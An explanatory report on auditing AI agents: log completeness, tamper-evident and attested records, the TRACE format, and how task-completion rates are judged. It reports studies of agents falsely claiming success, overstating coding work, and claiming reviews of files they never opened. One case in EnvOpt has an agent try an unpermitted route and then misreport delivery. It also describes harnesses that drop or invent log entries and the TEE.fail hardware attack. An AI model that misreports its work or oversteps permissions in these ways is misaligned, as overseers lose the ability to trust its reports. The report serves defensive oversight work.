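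Theodoro tested this by repeatedly stopping and restarting the programs that forward log entries. On average, 6.8% of the actions left no trace in any log or in the final state. Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults. In 269 of the remaining 277, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions. When the estimate was made without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs.

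The method works poorly when someone conceals actions, because it assumes the lost actions are typical. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that the final state couldn't show, and the share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19%. Nothing in the results revealed the problem. Even a correct estimate gives only the number of missing actions, not whether anyone approved them.

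### False entries

A false entry can be complete and well formed. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 defective variants of three invented decision records, each variant with a single fault. A format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were empty. A false record also passed all of Brandes's stricter checks, because they don't compare the record with what happened.

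Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Some respondents described colleagues who classified events favourably, adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them.

### Why it helps to fix the story early

A tamper-evident log is still useful because its writer has to commit to one account of events before knowing what other evidence will turn up. Crosby and Wallach accept that a dishonest client can put garbage into their log, but nobody can remove it afterwards without being detected.

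Suppose the airline's log contains the entry "refund succeeded", and a witness receives a checkpoint the same day. A week later, the bank finds no refund. The airline can't change the entry to "failed, will retry" and present the missing money as a known delay, so the false entry becomes evidence against it. The IETF's architecture for transparency services is likewise meant to ensure that people who make important statements can't "hide or shred the evidence" when it becomes inconvenient. In State E, an outside checkpoint would also stop the firm from inserting the fourth email into its March records after the auditor asks about it.

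*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) turned this idea into a working system for networks of computers. Each computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. If a computer misbehaves in a way that affects a correct one, the system eventually detects the fault and traces it to the computer responsible. A correct computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. An airline that did pay the refund could likewise show that its log entry, with the payment company's reference number, existed before the customer complained.

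A log entry can be independently checked only if someone else observed the event or its effects. The check also depends on how specific the entry is. "Request handled" could be true whether or not a refund was issued, but a bank can check an entry that gives the refund's amount, date and reference number.

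## Independent records and hardware attestation

A bank can check an agent's claim about a refund against its own record of the money. Nobody keeps an independent record of most of what an agent does. Dai and colleagues tested how much an auditor of coding agents could verify without such a record, and then built one.

An audit of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found that none kept a record an outsider could check. A language model classified each framework from its source code and had to cite a file and line for each judgement. A second model, from another company, gave the same result for fifteen frameworks and only partial credit to the other. Human reviewers re-checked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

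Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one framework, the coding tool Aider, and made Aider write false records in 28 runs. The hash chain verified in all 28. In 14 runs Aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a claim, which the model had never made, that all the tests had passed.

Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the unmodified harness failed to record tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, losing 37 of 412 calls in total. SWE-agent doesn't carry out the calls it rejects, so these gaps mostly hide failed attempts, and a count of the agent's mistakes would be too low.

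The number of misleading SWE-agent records depended on the model. By a slightly stricter count, 4 of 28 records were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator that switches models can therefore make its log less complete without changing the logging software. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent rather than the other harnesses.

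### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, and gave the records to models from three companies. The models correctly named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

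The readers did much worse at noticing changes. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, changed or added a single message in each copy. They refined the alterations until another model could not reliably pick out the altered copy, even with the original beside it.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
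| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, by a small margin over Gemini. It wrongly flagged 5% of clean records, and most records in practice are presumably clean. If 100 of 10,000 records were altered, Sonnet would flag about 49 of them along with 495 clean ones, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

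Omissions are especially hard to notice. When Dai and colleagues asked Sonnet directly whether Aider's records were faithful, it rejected all 14 that contained the invented claim about the tests, but only 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 faithful ones.

The models also overstated how often their evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words. They had to judge each passage they cited, and they claimed such support for 18 to 55 percentage points more of the passages than a mechanical check found. An AI reviewer's statement that the log "confirms" something is therefore weak evidence, because the reviewer may be citing the agent's own account.

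### Comparing two records of one run

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, and Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness. A logging server between the harness and the model stored every request and reply, and a second program logged which processes started and which files changed. Both programs wrote to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness's control, with timestamps from a public service.

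A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Suppose the airline had such a ledger, and its harness changed the result of the $686 refund in its own record:

| Message | Outside ledger | Harness's record |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests the refund | Present | Present |
| Payment tool returns "failed" | Present | Missing |
| Payment tool returns "succeeded" | Missing | Present |
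| Model's closing message | Present | Present |

When the script looks up each ledger entry in the record, it finds the "failed" result that the harness left out. When it looks up each record entry in the ledger, which Dai and colleagues call the reverse check, it finds the "succeeded" result that the model never received. Either check would expose this substitution, but only the first would catch a result that was merely omitted, and only the second would catch one that was merely invented.

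The most convincing test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the first run, then altered copies of 66 records. The script detected 64 of the alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for content missing from the ledger raised no false alarms. The check for messages missing from the record flagged 15 records, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. The script also flagged every record when it compared them with the ledger of a different run, which shows that the rules weren't simply too lax to find anything.

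An earlier test on 115 records went less smoothly. The script caught 109 alterations, but with the exemptions Dai and colleagues had planned in advance, it also flagged 37 clean records. That number fell to one only after they had seen the records and exempted more of the text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. A company that sets up such a comparison for its own harness should expect to make similar adjustments. In another test, a model tried to get false entries past the script and found one gap, which a small change to the rules closed.

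A harness could also give the model false text, which would then appear in both accounts. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the output of a failing test to a pass before the model received it. The log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it contained the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns to report success or failure. The 14 runs without tampering produced no false alarms.

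The exit code wouldn't help with the refund, however, because the payment company handles it on its own computers. A log of the airline's processes would show at most that some program had contacted the company. The second record of the result has to come from the payment company, or from a server between it and the harness.

The logging server added only about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, but the version Dai and colleagues built used 2.78 times as much.

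The ledger's main weakness is that the operator runs it. The harness couldn't write to the model-traffic part of the ledger or reach the model by another route, but the operator could rewrite the whole database. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. As a partial remedy, they retrieved the model provider's own stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so an auditor can't count on having all of them.

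The tasks were also short, at most seven minutes each, and all involved programming. Agents that work for days or mainly use outside services may produce records that are harder to compare.

### PeerReview's version of the idea

Comparing independent logs goes back to PeerReview, a 2007 system for networks of computers. In PeerReview the sender and the receiver both log each message, so if one computer hides or invents a message, its log contradicts the other's. Other computers act as witnesses and audit the logs. Haeberlen and colleagues assigned the witnesses by a hashing rule so that a dishonest computer couldn't choose its own. The witnesses checked the logs at random, because the work of checking everything would have grown with the square of the number of computers. Haeberlen and colleagues showed that the design was practical on a network file system, a peer-to-peer system and a system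 for sending data to many receivers.

Agents differ from these systems in two ways. PeerReview detects faults by comparing a computer's behaviour with that of a reference copy of its software. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a different answer on a second run does not prove a fault. Every computer in the network also takes part in PeerReview, but a bank or model provider keeps records for its own purposes and may not show them to a customer's lawyer without a court order.

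### Who else has a record

Since an operator's log can't prove its own completeness, an auditor has to look for parties that saw the action for reasons of their own. They see different parts of it:

| Source | What it sees | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The tool, the arguments and the decision to allow the call | Calls that go around it | Whoever runs it can read the customer data in every call |
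| Authorization server | Who approved what, and when | Whether the agent then did it | It collects employees' decisions and the names of recipients |
| Bank, mail server or other counterparty | The effect, such as money paid or an email delivered | What the agent told the customer, and attempts that never arrived | It already has the data, but an auditor would see somebody's account or mail |
| Model provider | Everything the harness sent to the model, and the replies | What the tools really did | It has to store whole conversations for as long as a dispute might arise |

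Gateways vary in how much they can record. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes one that inspects every tool call and response, and logs the agent, the tool, the parameters and the outcome. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect agents to tools.) By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns "allow" or "deny", and the harness makes any allowed call itself. Its log would then contain the permission for the airline's refund but not the "failed" result. An optional setting makes the gateway forward the call instead.

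Kodathala also offers a way to stop agents from bypassing the gateway. The gateway keeps the passwords for outside tools and releases them only for calls it has allowed. If nobody else has the password for the payment tool, the agent can't issue a refund without leaving a trace at the gateway. This doesn't work for tools that need no password, such as those that edit files on the agent's own machine.

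The model provider's records are weaker evidence than the 708 matching calls might suggest, because the provider receives tool results only from the harness. If the harness falsely reports that the refund succeeded, the provider will store the false report. When the provider's and harness's records agree about a tool result, they may therefore amount to one source. Some business customers also ask their provider not to keep conversations, and an operator that runs a model on its own servers has no outside provider.

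A provider could reduce the loss of privacy by keeping only a hash of each request and reply. The operator would keep the text and produce it in a dispute, and the auditor would check it against the hashes. If the operator withheld a call, the provider's list would still show that the call took place.

Who wrote a record matters as well as who stores it. An IETF draft of April 2026 proposes that a party independent of the operator should hold the evidence of what an agent did, which would stop the operator from changing it later. But if the operator's harness wrote the records, the independent party is still storing the operator's own account, which may have been inaccurate from the start.

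For a single disputed action, the best record is usually the one kept closest to the effect, such as the payment company's record of a refund or the receiving mail server's record of an email. Gateways are more useful for claims about everything an agent did in a month, because one gateway can cover many tools.

### How attestation identifies the recorder

The operator often runs the gateway or ledger and could replace it with a modified version. Zhang's log for personal computers has this weakness, and Zhang leaves a hardware defence, attestation, to future work. Attestation is a hardware-backed, signed statement of which software a machine loaded.

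It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that some processors provide. The processor encrypts the area's memory and shields it from the operating system and from the machine's administrators. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, compares it to a sealed room inside the chip. A recorder that runs there can prove its identity to an auditor as follows:

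1. The recorder's developer publishes the software and the hash that a processor should get when it loads the software.
2. The processor hashes the software as it loads it. This hash is the measurement.
3. The recorder creates a key pair for signing the log. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
4. The auditor sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The recorder hashes its public key together with the challenge. The processor signs the result along with the measurement.
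6. The auditor checks the processor's signature using the chip maker's published keys, and then compares the measurement, the public key and the challenge with the expected values.

In symbols, the processor produces:

```
binding   = H(log's public key, challenge)
signature = Sign(processor's key, measurement, binding)
```

Without the random-number challenge, an airline could show the auditor last month's statement from a machine that now runs different software. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* uses the same kind of random number when one agent has to prove to another that its evidence is fresh.

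The auditor now knows that the private key belongs to the published recorder, so any log entry with a valid signature came from that software. The airline can't read this key, so it can't re-sign an altered entry as it could with an ordinary key. It can still delete the log from its disk or restore an older copy, so outside checkpoints are as necessary as before.

The processor's measurement of the software loaded first may not cover everything that matters. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes an open-source gateway that hashes its own installed code, rules and settings at startup and adds the hash to the hardware's report. A modified gateway could add the hash of the genuine code instead, so the auditor also has to check the processor's measurement. The expected value for that measurement is optional in cMCP's configuration.

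A signature from such a gateway doesn't by itself show that the gateway used special hardware. cMCP has a software mode for trying it out, which signs records without a hardware report. In the June version, which *cMCP* (2026) documents, the automatic setting switched to this mode if it found no suitable hardware. Without such hardware, the later version refuses to start unless the operator has explicitly chosen software mode.

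### TRACE

On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a format for attested records of what an agent ran and which rules applied to it. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, contributed the specification, which it developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

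The format puts several existing standards together in one signed record. According to AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a record contains:

- the agent's identity
- the model's name, its version and a hash of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- the type of hardware and the measurement
- a hash of the policy (the rules for tool calls) and whether the recorder enforced it
- a hash of the list of tool calls, and their number
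- details of how the developers built the software
- a verifier's assessment and a link to an entry in a public log

An auditor can check the record without contacting whoever issued it. In AgenTrust's example, the list of tool calls appears only as a hash and the number 3, so a reader would need the list itself to know which tools the agent used. The cMCP gateway, TRACE's reference implementation, now adds the tool's name, the data class and the decision for each call. The arguments stay out of the record, which protects privacy. For the refund, the record would show that the agent called the payment tool with permission, but not the amount or whether the payment company issued the refund.

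Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that OPAQUE's chief executive expects widespread use of TRACE to let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, gives a narrower and more precise account. A record today covers the gateway: which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. The project plans to attest the server that runs the tool in a later phase.

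TRACE is a draft specification backed by a consortium, and its developers warn that it may change before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks. Such counts include automated installations, so they are a poor measure of how many companies use it. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as the host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

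Someone also has to appraise the evidence, and an auditor who relies on another party's appraisal has to trust that party. Siddique expects that producing the records will stay free but that vouching for them will become a commercial service, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. He concedes that this would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

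### What a genuine recorder can still get wrong

Attestation shows which program wrote a log, but that program may have received false information. If a payment tool's server returns "succeeded" without making the refund, an attested gateway that records tool results will sign "succeeded". The gateway's attestation doesn't cover the server or anything the agent does without using the gateway. The payment company's own record would expose the false result, with or without attestation.

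The measured software may also keep poor records. Siddique notes that attestation can prove which policy the gateway loaded, but not that it was the right policy. A policy that allows refunds of any amount without approval can be hashed and attested like any other. cMCP can also run in a "silent" mode, in which it evaluates the rules but neither blocks calls nor logs the result. A buyer therefore has to read the policy and check the mode as well as the signature.

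Genuine software can also have bugs. According to AgenTrust, version 0.3.0 of cMCP accepted tool calls without a password on all of the machine's network connections when started in software mode with its default address. Software mode has no attestation, but even in an attested gateway, a bug would leave the measurement matching the one the developer published, so auditors would need to know which published versions are unsafe.

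Attackers can compromise the hardware itself. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. Someone with a stolen key can sign a report that describes any software they like. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Siddique says attestation assumes attackers don't have it.

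This assumption suits an operator that rents its servers from a cloud company, because the operator's staff can't open the machines. It is much less reliable for an airline with its own data centre. If the airline is the suspect in a dispute, the auditor should ask who has physical access to the processor and prefer an attested recorder in somebody else's building.

### Proving which model answered

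Performance figures apply to a particular model, and a company can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. The provider's copies that Dai and colleagues retrieved show what text came back, but not which model produced it. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE points out that an operator may have an approved model's weights and still be unable to prove that this model ran unmodified.

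TRACE's hash of the weights could prove which model ran if the recorder computed the hash from the model in use. But most agents reach their model over the internet. A gateway on the operator's side has no access to the weights, so it can only copy a hash that someone else supplied. The example record names Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish, so an outsider couldn't compute the hash to check it.

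Proof of which model produced an answer would have to come from the machine that runs the model. An attested server could hash the weights as it loads them, then sign each answer together with the request and that hash. Customers wouldn't need to see the weights, but somebody they trust, such as the laboratory that tested the model, would have to confirm that the hash belongs to the right model. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so these need a protected mode too. TRACE's format already covers Nvidia's H100, but Siddique lists support for confidential graphics processors as future work.

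Researchers have also proposed methods that need no special hardware. A customer can send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test statistically whether the two sets of answers differ. The test can reveal that a provider has replaced the model altogether, but it can't show which model wrote a particular answer. If the provider sent only 5% of requests to a cheaper model, about 10 of 200 test answers would come from it, which may be too few to detect. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also answer those with the genuine model.

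A provider can publish a commitment to a model's weights, similar to a hash, and later prove cryptographically that those weights produced a particular answer from a particular request, without revealing the weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times in one run. For now, these proofs are more realistic for a few disputed answers than for a whole log, and they only work if the provider has kept the exact inputs and any random numbers the model used.

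## Task completion and who decides that a task is done

A buyer who has an agent's complete and unaltered log for a month will probably first want to know how many tasks the agent finished. The usual answer is the task completion rate:

completion rate = runs judged done / runs counted

The operator often chooses who or what judges whether a task is done and which runs count, and these choices can change the completion rate a great deal even if every log entry is true. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models control of a simulated two-armed robot and had a hidden program check whether the robot completed each task. Claude Opus 5, running in the harness Claude Code, reported success in 41 of 75 attempts and failure in 13. The other 21 hit a limit on time or tool calls before the agent reported anything. An operator that left out those 21 could publish a completion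 rate of 76% (41/54). Counting all 75 lowers the rate to 55%. According to the hidden program, the robot completed the task in 34 attempts, or 45%.

### Five possible judges

| Judge | Counts a run as done if | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its status field or closing message announces success | It announces work that failed or that it never did |
| The user | The user confirms the result, or doesn't complain | A customer may not notice a missing refund for a week, or may complain about a refusal that followed the rules |
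| A test | The result passes a program written beforehand | It can reject correct work and accept bad work |
| The final state of the system | The database matches the expected state | The expected state may be wrong or incomplete, and the check ignores what the agent told the user |
| Another AI model | The model reads the trajectory and decides that the agent succeeded | It can mistake confident wording for evidence |

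The easiest way to decide whether a task is done is to use the agent's own verdict, which is already in the log. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that a harness should instead leave the decision to a check that the agent can't write to. The paper cites a study of agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, where systems that reached their goals about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some agents reached the goal without recognising it, and others reported reaching it when they hadn't. An outside check also makes errors, so somebody still has to measure how often it accepts unfinished work.

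### False success in customer service

Advani measured how often agents claim success when the state of the system contradicts them. The larger of the study's two datasets has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents from eight model families serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The benchmark compares the final state of each run with the expected one, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

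A script then sorted the failed runs by their closing messages. It labelled a run a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "has been processed", and an honest failure if the message contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or offered to transfer the customer to a human. It labelled the run ambiguous if the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person checked 200 of the false-success and honest-failure labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

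These labels can be used to estimate the completion rate that an operator would publish if it believed its agents. The airline agents had 1,404 real successes, and about 177 of their 393 failures (45%) were false successes. If the agents had announced every real success, they would have claimed success in about 1,581 of 1,797 runs, or 88.0%, when the true rate was 78.1%.

| Domain | Runs | False successes among failures | True rate | Claimed rate | Claimed rate if ambiguous runs count too |
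|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 45% | 78.1% | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 47% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 3% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 91.4% |

The claimed rates leave out the ambiguous runs, which made up between 17% and 24% of failures. The last column shows how high the rates could be if those runs were included. The telecom agents completed 11 percentage points more of their tasks than the others, but a buyer who saw only the claimed rates would think that the agents did about equally well in all three domains.

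The telecom customers could check the state of the system, which may have made the agents less likely to report false successes. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one domain of this kind and it produced only 15 false successes. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, at 13% with GPT-5.2 and 79% with Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to write out reasons why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

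The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Each agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani analysed 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". Because this figure covers only failed runs, it can't be converted into a completion rate. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

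Advani left out two of AppWorld's four agent designs because they reported "success" 2,602 times and never reported "fail". A reader therefore can't tell from their entries which tasks failed.

### Why model judges miss false successes

Many operators can't check the final state of every run, so they ask another AI model to judge the run from its trajectory. Advani tested five such judges and measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

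The best judge score on tau2-bench across all the prompts was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when it read the trajectory without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only lists of software calls and had to separate false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.537.

The judges seem to have treated confident wording as evidence that a task was done. When they compared two failed tau2-bench runs, one that falsely claimed success and one that admitted failure, they usually found the honest run more suspicious. If an operator used such a judge to compare two agents that fail equally often, the agent that more often claimed success falsely would get the higher completion rate.

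Advani trained a much simpler program on word frequencies in labelled runs, and it did better than the model judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. Reviewers who checked the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. However, half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the program's AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from its own business.

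### Work reports by coding agents

Customer-service tasks are short and the claims about them are simple, but a coding agent may work for hours and then write a report with dozens of claims. Developers often read this report instead of the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions whose developers agreed to publish their logs.

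To find out how common the problem is, they drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where possible, and kept the 435 that were clearly about work done. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records established, and 100 had two or more.

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to find out what kinds of claim go wrong. They classified 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the mistake. Of these claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Most of the rest misreported an observation, credited a result to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

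The second sample contains only problems that a user noticed. Users easily notice when a program still crashes after the agent has announced a fix, but they may never notice a wrong number in the middle of a report. The product of the two percentages, about a quarter, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all reports that overstate success.

A report can be wrong about work that succeeded, so the 37.24% isn't a rate of false success either. One agent created the four new files as intended but reported that the number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10.

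Yang and colleagues also describe a failure that would look like a success in an accurate log. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the project's main repository, while the user wanted to update a proposed change in a contributor's separate copy. The tests and the upload were real, so a reader would have to compare the upload's destination with the request to find the error. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to correct a disputed claim.

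A newer model judge did better on these reports than Advani's results might suggest. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the records and asked for unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of them. A version that followed a checklist based on the known kinds of error found 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms. Yang's team wrote both the checklist and the reference labels, so the checklist might do less well against someone else's labels. The comparison still suggests that operators should give a judge the records and specific things to check.

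### Claims that the agent's own log contradicts

An agent's claim about its own steps is easier to check than one about the outside world, because checking it requires only a complete trajectory. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the model had received at least one line found only in that file.

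In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of the final reports from these runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. The share that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

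Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages won't apply to agents in general. But the method needs only a complete record of tool calls, so a buyer could use it to check any agent's report that it has read a whole contract or a year of invoices.

Agents' claims to have tested their own work need the same caution. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, of which 35 ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. In three of these cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed something outside its own work, such as a defect in its test program, and the benchmark's test then failed on the same point.

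### Web pages with planted faults

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal copy of a website and once on a copy with a planted fault. For example, one page ignored a click, and another displayed "Saved" without saving anything. A competent user could work around every fault, and the researchers scored each run only on the website's stored data. The faults lowered the pass rates of six agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, by an average of 22.9 percentage points. People's pass rate fell by 10 points on their first attempt at a subset of the tasks.

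Agents often declared runs on altered pages finished when they had failed. This was true of 54% to 85% of the runs declared finished, depending on the agent. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues could classify, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. An agent can also declare a run finished because it has given up, so not all of these declarations are false claims of success.

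One common fault was a forged confirmation from the server, and 70% of the runs that contained it failed. In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order again. Even an accurate log of this run would support the false claim that the return had gone through, but the order's status would show that it hadn't.

### Where agents report well

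On robot tasks in *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of the failed episodes with Claude Code and 70.9% of those with OpenAI's Codex ended in a claim of completion, although the failure was often visible in the camera images. In a separate test, telling the agent which individual movements had failed lowered the share of failed episodes ending in such a claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

The agents in CodeActionBench did better. The benchmark's instructions are to end a run when they have finished or can't proceed, and to state whether they succeeded. Being able to report failure as a normal outcome may have helped.

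| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Reported as success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Reported as failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Reported as failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Reported as success | 3 | 13 | 11 |

The remaining attempts ended without a report. The agents reported nearly all their real successes, so making that assumption in the tau2-bench calculation raises the claimed rates only a little. Across the three columns, 40 of the 42 reports of failure were correct, compared with 120 of the 147 reports of success. An operator can usually believe an agent that reports failure, so time spent checking is better spent on the claimed successes.

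GPT-6 Astra made few false claims of success here, but it understated its progress in a study of progress reports. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, required agents to end every message to a tau2-bench customer with a tag naming the stage of the task, because some harnesses use such reports to decide whether to continue. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag in 87% to 99% of cases before acting and after completing the task, but in only 6% to 12% in between. When they were wrong, they usually named a stage they had already passed.

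GPT-6 Astra reported the task's status correctly in all 726 cases in the middle of a task, but in only 48.1% of cases after completion, when it often still reported the work as unfinished. Some of these tasks ended with a transfer to a human, which the agent may not have regarded as a solution. Astra also wrapped its replies in an extra layer of formatting, and the study's strict parser rejected all of its tags. An operator's script that was equally strict would have recorded zero accuracy for an agent that was mostly right.

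### Tests that reject correct work

Coding benchmarks use tests that the agent can't see or change, so it can't grade itself. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from real software projects. An agent's solution counts as correct if it passes tests based on the original human fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

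Of the audited problems, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

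The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that a model often failed, and those are more likely to have broken tests. If all the unaudited problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. OpenAI also found that the models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which biased the benchmark in the agents' favour.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, and its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task in which a function should return "true" if a value is not in a list. The tests reject the correct solution because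 they come from a version of the software in which the function did the opposite.

Work that isn't good enough can also pass tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, would have rejected many of the AI-written changes they reviewed, all of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable without having it reviewed. OpenAI's audit makes this assumption doubtful, so the study is informative only about tests that are too lenient.

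Checking the final state of the system also doesn't show what the agent said or did earlier. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to deliver audio clips and report accurately on the delivery. Both agents first tried a route they had no permission for, and the tool refused. One agent admitted this to the user, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later delivered them properly and received full marks, because the checking program checked only the clips and the delivery receipt. The verdict on completion was right, but an operator couldn't tell from it whether the agent's messages were true or whether it had broken any rules.

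### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true completion rate from the observed one. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of completed runs it counts as done, and its specificity, which is the share of failed runs it counts as not done.

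The observed rate, p, includes the completed runs that the judge recognises and the failed runs that it wrongly accepts. If θ is the true rate, then:

```
p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)
```

Solving for θ gives the correction:

```
θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

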